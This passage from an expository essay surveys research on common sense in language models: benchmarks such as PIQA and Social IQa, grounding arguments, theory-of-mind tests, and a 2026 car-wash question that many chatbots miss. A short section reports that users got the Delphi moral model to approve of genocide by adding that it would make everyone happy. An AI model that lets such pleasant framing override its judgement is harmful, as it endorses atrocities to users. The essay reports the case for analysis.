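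Repairing the tests did not help, because the revised versions mostly ranked the models as the originals had. WinoWhat ranked them differently, but its correlation with false beliefs was only 0.35. The tests also did not reliably predict performance on tasks from their own area, which they should have done if Social IQa measured a distinct social ability and PIQA a physical one.

Gevers and Daelemans next removed the part of each score that the model's size, family and general ability could explain, and correlated what was left. None of the correlations was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Some were still large, notably the one between HellaSwag and TRIP, and the study included only 23 models, so it could easily have missed a real connection.

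Another analysis was more favourable to the tests. Gevers and Daelemans fitted a formula to five model families and used it to predict scores in the sixth. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation between models that the predictions explain. R² falls below zero when the predictions are worse than guessing the average. Predictions of false-belief scores from size and general ability alone had an R² of about −0.28, and adding commonsense scores raised it to 0.48. For TRIP, it rose from 0.04 to 0.45. The gain was smaller for presupposition, and there was none for sarcasm or emotions.

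Some of the weak results may come from the tasks themselves. The emotion task had only 31 questions, so chance could shift a model's score by about nine points. The study also can't show how much common sense the best models of 2026 have, because it included no frontier models. Its newest model dates from 2024, and several others are far weaker.

The missing correlations after the controls are evidence against treating these tests as measures of a separate faculty, but they don't show that the models lack common sense. A model learns grammar, science and everyday facts from the same text during pretraining. If common sense improves along with everything else, removing general ability from the scores also removes much of the common sense.

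Still, it is a good reason not to treat a score on HellaSwag or WinoGrande as proof that common sense is solved. Zellers and colleagues proposed in 2019 that when models beat a test, researchers should build another in the same format, using the newest models as the filter, and consider the task solved only when they can no longer do so. That may be too strict, since a filter that searches long enough will find some weakness in almost any system. But the standard is right to depend on whether people can still write easy questions that the best current models get wrong.

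## PIQA and whether physical common sense can be learned from text

Zellers and colleagues suspected that people choose the right ending in HellaSwag by picturing the scene, which a program trained only on text presumably can't do. Philosophers and linguists had made more ambitious versions of this argument. Some held that a machine can't know what words mean if nothing has ever connected them to things outside language. Others predicted that a machine trained on text would get simple questions about the physical world wrong. Many people believed both, but the claims need different evidence, because a program might answer every question about coffee cups correctly and still, on some theories of meaning, not know what "cup" means.

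### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually manage it, as cryptologists have with ancient scripts, by drawing on what they know about the world and about language. But a person with no first language would go from one definition to the next without ever learning what the characters mean. Harnad thought a computer program was like this person, because it moves symbols around according to their shapes, and the symbols have meaning only for the people who read them.

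He was building on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules and produces perfect Chinese replies without understanding any of them. But as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, Harnad hoped to solve the problem. His solution went roughly like this:

1. The learner's senses register the shapes that horses cast on the eye. This is enough to tell two horses apart.
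2. A neural network learns which features reliably distinguish horses from donkeys and everything else, and connects them to the name "horse". It does the same for "stripes".
3. The learner combines the names. A zebra is a horse with stripes, so someone who has seen horses and stripes could recognise a zebra at first sight.

Most words can therefore get their meaning from other words, as long as the learner has connected some words directly to the world. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network of words and examines how small that starting vocabulary could be. So even on Harnad's account, people can learn much of what they know about the world through language.

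### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied this reasoning to language models. They defined meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

which consists of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to get across. To understand an expression is to work out i from e. Someone who says "Open the window!" has an actual window in mind. A model in pretraining sees only the expressions, so, they argued, it has no way to learn the relation.

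In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict how B will reply to A, then cuts the cable and replies in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus has no useful advice, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks. When Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

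The octopus story conflates the claim about meaning with a claim about performance. Bender and Koller said that the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" refers to, and also that it would eventually be exposed. They argued that people constantly say new things, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. This argument has the same flaw as Bar-Hillel's about infinitely many facts, since a system that generalises doesn't have to memorise each case.

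The octopus also has far less text to learn from than a language model. It overhears two people chatting, while a model trains on web pages about bears, sticks and what to do when attacked. Bender and Koller replied that the amount of text is irrelevant. That may be right about meaning, but the amount of text does affect how good the advice is. A current chatbot can readily suggest how to defend yourself from a bear with two sticks.

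Bender and Koller came close to separating the two claims themselves. Some researchers were training translation programs on English and French text without indicating which sentences corresponded. Bender and Koller wrote that if such programs ever matched ordinary translation software, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they added that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If one can always reply this way, no test score counts against the claim about meaning.

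Their argument is also narrower than people sometimes assume. They exempted models whose training data link text to something beyond it, such as photographs or labels showing how two sentences are related. Developers now train most chatbots partly on images and on people's judgements of the chatbots' answers. It is debatable whether a model can learn something about what a user meant from a judgement that an answer was helpful, but that judgement is still more than text alone.

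Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, still denied that ChatGPT understands, while admitting that its abilities had surprised everyone and that nobody could explain them. For Harnad, understanding involves both being able to do things with language and feeling what it is like to understand a sentence. He held that GPT-4 could do the first to an astounding degree but feels nothing. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues instead that grounding comes in degrees and that language models already have an elementary form of it, through how they use words, their place in a community of speakers and their causal links to the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" on the question, and more test scores are unlikely to settle it.

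### What nobody bothers to write

The claim about performance usually rests on reporting bias, the tendency of people to write about what is unusual and leave out what is obvious. Gordon and Van Durme, who named the problem in 2013, found that web text mentions people murdering more often than it mentions them breathing. A program that treated these counts as real frequencies would estimate that people murder more often than they breathe. The makers of Cyc and ATOMIC also worried that text leaves out the obvious.

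Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave the best-known example of the claim that machines can't learn physical common sense from text, on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, noted that a year later GPT-4 could easily reason about such things. According to OpenAI, most of GPT-4's pretraining data ended in September 2021, four months before the interview, so the model probably hadn't just read LeCun's answer. GPT-4 could also take images as input, so it isn't a perfectly clean test of learning from text, but this question hardly requires pictures. People write about wheeling a cake into the dining room on a trolley,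 and about someone bumping a table and spilling the coffee.

LeCun also has a more general argument, about quantity. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* records a calculation he gave in March 2024. A large language model trains on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, which a person would need 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 20 million bytes a second, that makes

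16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 10^15 bytes

or roughly fifty times as much. LeCun concluded that most of what people know comes from observing and interacting with the world.

That may well be true of people, but it is weaker evidence about how much a machine can learn from text, because bytes measure the size of a signal and not how much useful information it contains. Each moment of vision is much like the last, while a sentence contains what somebody thought worth saying. People born blind miss nearly all of those bytes and still know that a cup moves with the table, although they can learn this by touch.

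### PIQA

In *PIQA*, Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) turned the claim about performance into a test. Each question gives an everyday goal and two ways to reach it, one of which is sensible. For example, to find something you have lost on the carpet, you can cover the end of your vacuum cleaner with either a solid seal or a hair net and turn it on. A solid seal stops the air, while a hair net lets the air through and catches the lost item. Another question is about making an outdoor pillow by blowing into either a tin can or a trash bag.

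The researchers had noticed that people asked to invent everyday physical tasks kept returning to forks and hammers. So they showed each online worker a page from Instructables, a website where people explain how to make things, and asked for two tasks it brought to mind. For each task, the worker wrote a goal, a solution and a "trick", a similar solution that would fail. In about 60% of the questions, the solution and the trick differ by only a word or two. The researchers then used AFLite with BERT to delete questions that had easy clues. That left more than 16,000 questions for training, about 2,000 for development and 3,000 for the final test.

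People scored 94.9% on PIQA, though this score came from majority votes among workers who had already done well on a qualifying test. RoBERTa, the best model at launch, scored 77.1% after fine-tuning. BERT scored lowest, as one would expect, since the filter that chose the questions used BERT.

RoBERTa's mistakes looked like gaps in physical knowledge. It got about 90% right when the two solutions differed by the word "spoon", but only 75% when they differed by "water", even though it had trained on 300 such examples. Water has many more uses than a spoon, and replacing it with milk or alcohol can have bad results. When the solutions differed by "before" and "after", or "top" and "bottom", RoBERTa did little better than guessing. For instance, it chose to remove a strawberry's stem by pushing a straw in from the top, where the stem is.

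Scores rose quickly, as they had on the other tests:

| Date | Model | PIQA score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | BERT-Large, fine-tuned | 66.8% |
| 2019 | The first GPT, fine-tuned | 69.2% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned | 77.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, a few examples in the prompt | 82.8% |
| 2021 | UNICORN, fine-tuned on several commonsense tests | 90.1% |
| 2023 | PaLM 2-L, a Google model, one example in the prompt | 85.0% |
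| | People | 94.9% |

Developers later moved on to harder versions of PIQA, such as *Global PIQA*, which 335 researchers from 65 countries wrote in 2025. Its questions are in over 100 languages, and many are about local foods and customs. That November, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-3's score can show what text alone teaches because GPT-3 trained only on text, whereas Gemini also trained on images and video.

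Some of the answers may have been in GPT-3's training text, which included some of the web pages that the workers used. OpenAI's check flagged 29% of the questions as overlapping with that text, and GPT-3 scored about three points lower on the rest. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so OpenAI suspected that the overlapping questions were easier. Either way, a three-point drop is too small to explain a score 30 points above chance.

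Bisk and colleagues had thought that models trained on large web crawls might eventually outscore people on PIQA, but wrote that matching people through heavy fine-tuning on similar data was "*not the point*". In their view, knowledge should come from interaction with the world, with language as a way to pass it on. This is a claim that a particular method is necessary, and PIQA could have supported it only if models trained on text had kept failing. The test also somewhat favored such models, because its material came from a website full of written instructions.

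*PROST* (2021) tried to test the claim without that help. Its 18,736 questions about ten physical concepts were generated from 14 templates, and models had to answer them zero-shot. The models did badly, and larger ones did only slightly better. The paper took this as support for the view that a lack of real-world experience limits what language models can do. But the models' answers changed when the options were reordered, and the models struggled when a question asked for the "least" instead of the "most". A model that can't handle "least" can get such questions wrong even if it knows the physical facts, so at least some of these mistakes were probably elicitation failures.

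### How text can carry a fact nobody states

Probably nobody has ever written that a wardrobe is larger than a toaster. Even so, ordinary writing contains many clues to it. Suppose a reader who knows nothing about either object starts with even odds, and judges how much likelier each sentence would be if the wardrobe were the larger one. The numbers here are invented:

| Sentence | How many times likelier if the wardrobe is larger |
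|---|---|
| "Two men carried the wardrobe upstairs." | 3 |
| "She left with the toaster under her arm." | 4 |
| "He hid in the wardrobe." | 5 |
| "The wardrobe stood on the shelf, next to the toaster." | ½ |

By Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies these together:

3 × 4 × 5 × ½ = 30

The odds are now 30 to 1, or about 97%, even though the last sentence, about a doll's house, favours the wrong answer. Much weaker clues also add up. A hundred sentences that are each only 1.1 times as likely if the wardrobe is larger would give odds of nearly 14,000 to 1, if they were independent. Real sentences aren't fully independent, and if writers misrepresent something in the same way every time, more text won't correct it. Reporting bias does much more harm through this kind of misrepresentation than by leaving out the plain statement.

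Pretraining doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but a model predicting the next word after "She tried to carry the wardrobe under her" will do better if its parameters somehow reflect the size of wardrobes. Storing a rough size for each object also takes far less capacity than storing an answer for every pair. McCarthy preferred general rules for the same reason.

Researchers had evidence before PIQA that text contains information about the physical world. Bisk and colleagues cite work by Forbes and Choi, who in 2017 used verbs to infer the properties of objects. If someone enters a house, for example, the house is probably bigger than the person. But language models may not use this information reliably. *POSQA* (2023) asked them simple questions about which of two objects is larger. Even the largest models did poorly zero-shot, and the wording of the prompt could easily mislead them.

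### Colours without eyes

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou et al., 2021) examined what models represent instead of counting right answers. It compared the lists of numbers that language models use to represent colour words with CIELAB, a standard way of arranging colours so that the distance between two of them reflects how different they look to people. The two agree if, for example, orange is close to red and far from blue in both. They agreed significantly more than chance would produce, and better for warm colours than for cool ones. The models had learned some of the structure of colour vision from the way people use colour words, without ever seeing a colour.

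This still doesn't connect "red" to anything red. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested how much more information a model would need to make such connections. They gave models, the largest being the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a few examples that tied words to a simple world written out in text. For directions, a prompt might pair the word "left" with a grid containing a marked square, then show a grid for which the answer was "right". For colours, the prompts paired names with amounts of red, green and blue. The smaller models mostly failed, but the largest could often name directions and colours that the examples had left out.

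GPT-3's training data presumably included web pages that list colour codes next to their names, so Patel and Pavlick added a control. They rotated the whole colour space, so that each name moved to a new point but the relations between the names stayed the same. GPT-3 could still do the task, but it failed when they assigned the names at random. So the model was relying on relations it had learned from text, and a few examples were enough to attach them to something new. Harnad's learner has to ground its first words before it can use language, but a language model seems able to learn the relations first and ground them later. However, the "world" in this experiment was itself text, which is much simpler than a room full of objects.

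Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found clearer limits in their *Nature Human Behaviour* study, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*. They took existing ratings of 4,442 words on many scales, collected from over 4,000 people, and asked models from OpenAI and Google to rate the same words. Some scales, such as how pleasant a thing is, had little to do with the senses. Others measured how strongly people experience a thing through sight, smell or touch, or how much they use the hand, foot or mouth in dealing with it.

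The models came closest to people on scales unrelated to the senses, did worse on sensory scales, and did worst on scales about movement. Models also trained on images were closer to people on scales related to vision. Those models were also newer, so images may not explain the whole difference, but the difference appeared where images would be expected to help. These results are the best evidence that text poorly conveys some of what people know about things. But they concern how people rate their own experience, and a model can misjudge how much the feet matter to the idea of dancing and still answer practical questions about dancing correctly.

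An informal experiment from 2023 found a similar mismatch. In xcorr's *Does GPT-4 have common sense?*, a blogger asked GPT-4 to pick the odd one out from each of a thousand sets of three objects. It agreed with people 63% of the time, where guessing gives 33% and the best possible score was about 92%. From an anchor, a banana peel and a recorder, most people picked the banana peel, but GPT-4 picked the anchor because it is heavy, which is also a real difference. The blogger took the results as a reason to doubt that such a model would pick up the unstated core of human ethics. They are weak evidence for that, especially since the task has no right answers and people had seen pictures while GPT-4 had only words.

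### Videos and robot arms

Training on images removed one version of the grounding argument almost at once. Bender and Koller had imagined a model that trains on text and unlabelled photographs, with nothing to link them, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They thought the test obviously unfair. Developers supplied the link by training models on pictures with captions, and the models learned to answer such questions. This is quite close to Harnad's 1990 suggestion that a neural network could learn to connect names to what the senses register. Harnad now sets a stricter standard, asking for a robot that can do everything people do with both words and things.

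Video has been harder. Psychologists test infants by timing how long they stare at something impossible, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method for V-JEPA, a model that LeCun's group at Meta had trained to predict missing parts of videos. V-JEPA predicts an abstract summary of what comes next rather than every pixel. The researchers showed it pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, and counted an answer as right if its prediction error was larger for the impossible clip. V-JEPA scored 98% on a test called IntPhys, while the video-capable chatbots they tried were close to chance. According to a talk summary by Stellar Moments, LeCun called V-JEPA the first model he had seen with "some level of common sense".

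The success didn't carry over to harder clips. A few months later Meta released IntPhys 2, which tests similar principles, such as that objects don't vanish or pass through each other, in more complicated scenes. Most models scored about 50%, no better than guessing, while people were nearly perfect. So video training wasn't enough either, at least in 2025. The chatbots' results are more relevant to the argument about text, because a chatbot will say that a ball can't vanish behind a screen, yet the ones tested couldn't reliably spot it happening.

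Robots show a similar gap between knowing and doing, but it can be narrowed. Google's 2023 system RT-2 began as a model trained on web text and images, and its developers then trained it on recordings of robots at work. When asked for something to use as an improvised hammer, it picked up a rock. It succeeded 62% of the time in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for an earlier system without the web training. Common sense from the web evidently helped the robot once some robot data had connected that knowledge to movement.

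Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) trained instead on over a million hours of video, and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then control robot arms in laboratories it had no data from, and it moved a cup to a new place in 80% of attempts. But it grasped a box only 25% of the time, much less often than a small child would.

### Which grounding argument survives?

The prediction that text leaves out too much for a machine to answer ordinary physical questions has failed. GPT-3's score on PIQA was already strong evidence against it, and the table example also counted against it. Models still make physical mistakes, and some researchers blame a lack of experience. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reports this explanation for weaknesses in basic cognitive skills, alongside others such as the way models spread their attention over a long problem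 and their training to predict words. A mistake alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

The claim about meaning has not been refuted, largely because nothing in these experiments could have refuted it. If meaning is by definition a link to something outside language, a system with no such link has no meaning, however well it answers. One can accept this and still expect the system to give good advice about bears, so the claim is little help in predicting what AI will be able to do.

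A more modest version of the claim has better evidence behind it. A machine can learn a lot about the physical world from text, but text alone doesn't teach it to see that something is wrong in a video, or how hard to grip a box. The study of word ratings and the robot results both fit this. Dreyfus, who thought that intelligence depends on having a body, might have liked this view, though he would have expected a machine without a body to fail long before it had to grip anything. The claim is also partly obvious, since no one learns to ride a bicycle from a book. It is still unclear how much experience a machine needs once it has learned from text, but RT-2 suggests that it may need much less than a child does.

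LeCun still takes the stronger view. In Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he says that scaling up language models will not lead to human-level AI. In 2026 he told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that for everyday things needing a little common sense, and certainly for planning, such models are "just never going to get there". He wants systems that predict the consequences of their actions before they act, which is a reasonable goal for robots. But he made much the same forecast about the table, and it was wrong within about a year. His own approach has also progressed more slowly than he hoped. He concentrated on video because he believed a machine that could learn from video could learn everything else, but he told the American Academy of Arts & Sciences that this kind of learning had turned out to be much harder from video than from text.

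## Social IQa and false-belief tests: common sense about people

Writers rarely mention that a cup moves with the table it stands on, but they often write about what people want, fear and misunderstand. Text might therefore teach a machine more about people than about physical objects. Social common sense includes knowing why people do things, how others will probably react and what counts as rude or kind. Psychologists call the ability to track other people's knowledge, wishes and beliefs theory of mind. They developed tests of it for children, and researchers now give these tests to language models.

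### Social IQa

*Social IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) contains 37,588 questions about everyday situations, each with three possible answers. Online workers wrote them from events in ATOMIC. In one, Tracy accidentally presses up against Austin in a small elevator, and it is awkward. Did she do it to get very close to Austin, to squeeze into the elevator, or to flirt with him? Readers choose the second answer without much thought.

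SWAG had shown that models can identify wrong answers by their style. Sap and colleagues therefore took some of their wrong answers from people who were correctly answering a different question. If Alex spills food all over the floor, for example, someone asked what happened beforehand might write that Alex had slippery hands. That sounds natural but is wrong as an answer to what Alex will want to do next. Some clues remained, since BERT-large scored 45.5% when it saw only the three answers, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

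With the full questions, BERT-large scored 64.5% after fine-tuning, compared with 84.4% for people. It sometimes gave an answer that suited the wrong person. When Alex beat the older and stronger Aubrey at arm wrestling, BERT attributed the loser's feelings to Alex. By 2021 the fine-tuned model UNICORN had reached 83.2%, about a point below people.

The human score is low for questions that are supposed to be easy. The official answers are the ones most workers chose when they checked the questions, yet new workers disagreed with about one in six of them. Some of those workers were probably careless, but some of the answers are doubtful. For example, the official answer to the arm wrestling question is that Alex feels "boastful", which is at best the least bad of the three options. Gevers and Daelemans used a 2026 revision that kept only about 1,300 of the roughly 2,000 questions in the original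 validation set. A model that scores well above 84% on the original may just have learned the habits of the people who wrote the questions.

### Where will Sally look?

False-belief tests have clearer answers. In the classic story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back for her marble. Where will she look?

| Event | Where the marble is | Where Sally thinks it is |
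|---|---|---|
| Sally puts the marble in the basket | basket | basket |
| Sally leaves | basket | basket |
| Anne moves the marble | box | basket |
| Sally comes back | box | basket |

She will look in the basket. Children usually start to get this right around age four, and younger ones tend to point to the box. The belief has to be false for the test to work, because otherwise a child could answer correctly just by saying where the marble is.

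Harder versions test whether a model can work out what one person thinks another believes. If Sally secretly watched through the window, she will go to the box, but Anne will expect her to go to the basket.

### Kosinski's result and Ullman's alterations

In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* that language models could pass such tests although nobody had designed them to. He suggested that the ability might be a by-product of learning language. Stories often involve characters with different beliefs, so a model that keeps track of those beliefs will predict the text better.

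One of his stories is about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it. She reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99% probability of being the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of". When Sam opens the bag and looks inside, the model gave "popcorn" a 100% probability.

The Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman replied within weeks. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to the story, each of which removes Sam's reason to expect chocolate:

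| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" as Sam's belief |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

GPT-3.5 did no better with a story like Sally's, in which Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is out. It assigned a 99% probability to Mark thinking the cat was in the basket, even though Mark had moved it to the box himself.

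Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. A program that answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261 has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. This is a good argument about GPT-3.5, though the failures were sensitive to small changes in the prompt. In the transparent-bag story, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn when completing a sentence about what Sam loves eating. Ullman had first reported the opposite, apparently because of an extra space in the prompt. If a space can change the answer, a single wrong answer is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

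Some of the failures may have come from a gap in common sense about seeing rather than about beliefs. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story a little at a time to find out where models went wrong. The models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model with this gap could still handle beliefs correctly once it knew what Sam had seen.

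Kosinski then made his test much stricter. The final version has 40 tasks, each with three control stories in which the character's belief is true because Sam looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. Each of the four stories also has a reversed version, with popcorn and chocolate swapped, and each of the eight has two prompts. A model has to complete all 16 prompts correctly to solve the task. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do, while GPT-3.5 solved 20% and older models none.

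The scoring is harsh. A model that got each prompt right 98% of the time, independently, would solve only

0.98^16 ≈ 0.72

or 72% of the tasks. GPT-4's failures on a quarter of them are therefore compatible with very few wrong answers. Ullman was right about GPT-3.5, as Kosinski's own stricter test confirmed, but the criticism had much less force against the next model.

### People fail some of them too

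Ullman had assumed that his changes wouldn't matter to anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, checked this with 757 people, who failed on half of the altered versions. The GPT models also did badly on them. Part of what looked like a flaw specific to machines may be the ordinary habit of following a familiar story without noticing a changed detail.

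The study compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with 1,907 people across several kinds of test. Strachan and colleagues added new questions to the published ones in case the models had memorised the answers. The people and the models all did almost perfectly on the standard false-belief stories. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony and hints, and at explaining stories that involve lies and misunderstandings.

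GPT-4 did worse than people only at spotting a faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes Jill will get new ones. Lisa obviously didn't know the curtains were new, but when asked whether she knew, GPT-4 tended to answer that the story doesn't make this clear. Of 349 answers from the GPT models, only two claimed that the speaker had known. When the researchers asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every question right. So this was an elicitation failure, and the researchers suspected that training to avoid unsupported claims had made the model too cautious.

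LLaMA2 had the opposite problem. It beat people on the original faux pas questions, but follow-up tests suggested that it tended to say a character didn't know something whether or not that was true. The original scores alone would have been misleading about both models.

### GPT-5 and other recent models

These results are now mostly outdated. In a false-belief experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 gave about 100% to the container where the character believed the object was and 0% to the one where it really was. The older GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were much less consistent.

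GPT-5 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested several such models, including GPT-5 and Claude, on new stories based on Ullman's alterations, since the models might have seen the originals in training. The reasoning models were consistently less sensitive to small changes. De Haan and colleagues thought the models had become more reliable at finding answers already within reach, and doubted that they had gained a new kind of reasoning about minds. If that is right, many of the earlier mistakes were elicitation failures.

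Scale also helps. In a study of 41 open-weight models by Trott and colleagues, described in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), larger models were more sensitive to what characters could be expected to know, but statistics learned from language didn't fully account for how people answered.

There is also some evidence from inside the models. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained linear classifiers, much like the ones in AFLite, on the internal numbers of two small models. The researchers found separate traces of what was true in a story and what a character believed. Pushing the numbers in the direction the classifiers had found changed the models' answers, so the traces affected what the models said. But the traces of characters' beliefs shifted when the researchers changed prompt details that shouldn't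 matter, which was apparently one cause of the small models' unreliable answers.

Giving Sally a false belief is harder than answering questions about it. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the harder task. A model received a goal, such as making one character believe that an object is in a room when it is no longer there, and had to achieve it by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. The harder goals involved beliefs about beliefs, or several beliefs at once. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. However, people performed more consistently when the same problem was moved to a different setting, such as from a hospital to a wedding reception.

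Models and people were both better at creating true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for alignment, which seems optimistic. As they point out, creating a false belief requires hiding something from the character, which makes it harder regardless of any scruples about deception.

Models still have trouble understanding other people's perspectives when the test uses pictures. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, gave nine frontier models the Director Task, in which a director asks for an object but can't see everything the listener can. If the director asks for the smallest candle, the listener should ignore an even smaller one that the director can't see. Without written reasoning, the models made the self-centred choice on 78% of trials, as children tend to do. Written reasoning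 fixed this for several of them.

The same models were also tested on animations of triangles that move as if one were, for example, coaxing the other. They attributed less intention to the movements than most adults do. The model closest to typical adults on one task was not the closest on the other. A model may be very good at stories and poor at noticing what someone else can see, so asking whether it simply has theory of mind is probably a mistake.

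### How much do people agree?

All these comparisons treat human performance as a single number. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) argue that this is wrong for common sense, because people disagree about what is obvious. They cite an audit in which new raters contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers in AI commonsense tests.

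Their own test has no official answers. It uses 4,407 statements from sources that include ConceptNet, ATOMIC, news, political campaign emails and books of aphorisms. Each of 2,046 people rated 50 statements, so each statement had an average of 23 raters. For each one, they said whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would. The researchers put the same questions to 35 language models.

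A model's consensus score, C, is the share of statements on which its own answer matches the human majority. Its awareness score, A, is the share on which it correctly predicts that majority. The overall score is

M = √(C × A)

For GPT-5, C was 71.9% and A was 79.6%, which makes M about 75.7%. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3%, higher than 64.5% of the people. Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the median person. Some much smaller models did as well as the famous ones. Flan-T5-XXL, for example, has 11 billion parameters and scored 80.4%.

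Nguyen and colleagues also measured how widely people agree on each statement. When they split the people at random into two halves, the halves' scores for the statements correlated at only 0.60. The highest correlation for any model, using its answer probabilities in place of a population, was 0.43. Some of the disagreement between the halves must be noise, since each half supplied only about a dozen ratings per statement, but much of it is real. For example, 12 of 21 people agreed with the statement "Eighty percent of success is showing up."

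That statement also shows the weakness of the method. Whether success is mostly showing up is a matter of opinion, and so is much of what campaign emails contain. A model can disagree with a narrow majority about such things and still understand everyday life. Almost all the models scored significantly higher on facts and on statements about the physical world, and lower on figures of speech and statements about society. People also agree most about plain physical facts, according to *Commonsensicality*, CSSLab's summary of the earlier study that collected the ratings. If common sense means only what nearly everyone knows, the models have more of it than their overall scores suggest.

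GPT-5 scored higher at predicting what most people think than at agreeing with them. Prediction is arguably the more useful skill for a system that has to deal with people. The raters were nearly all Americans working on one website, so a different group could rank the models differently.

The criticism of a single "human level" is more convincing than the ranking. On Social IQa, the human score of 84.4% reflects both mistakes and reasonable disagreement, and a model can match it without making the same choices as any actual person. Nguyen and colleagues instead report the share of people a model outscores. This measure works less well for Sally's marble, which has a right answer that nearly all adults give. Even there, researchers have to test people on each new version, as Strachan and colleagues found with Ullman's stories.

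### Delphi

Delphi, Choi's model for predicting people's moral judgements, applied the approach behind Social IQa to a subject where people disagree even more. It could often take account of circumstances. For example, it labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save your child as acceptable, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as wrong.

Soon after its developers put it online in 2021, users got it to approve of genocide by adding that the genocide would make everybody happy. A few pleasant words outweighed the rest of the sentence, much as the label on the bag outweighed the rest of the story for GPT-3.5. Its high approval ratings on ordinary questions hadn't revealed this weakness, because hardly anyone writing everyday moral questions would think to include one like that.

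## The car wash question: easy questions that models of 2026 still miss

Mentioning a short distance can mislead much newer models, just as a few pleasant words misled Delphi. In February 2026 a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four said to walk. The correct answer is to drive, which takes one step of reasoning because the car has to be at the car wash. The post spread quickly. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* quotes a chatbot that advised, "Drive only if you're already in the car and it's unsafe to walk."

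Within days, the software company Opper tried the question on 53 models. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 11 of them said "drive" on the first try. When Opper asked each model ten more times, only five were right every time and 33 were wrong every time. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Two models from Perplexity said "drive" on the first try because, they argued, producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs, one of them made the same argument every time but concluded that you should walk.

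Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question online, and 71.5% said "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better. Wunderlich had expected far more people to get it right. Many respondents presumably clicked one of the two buttons without thinking much, but the result still shows that some people get the question wrong.

### What distance does to the answer

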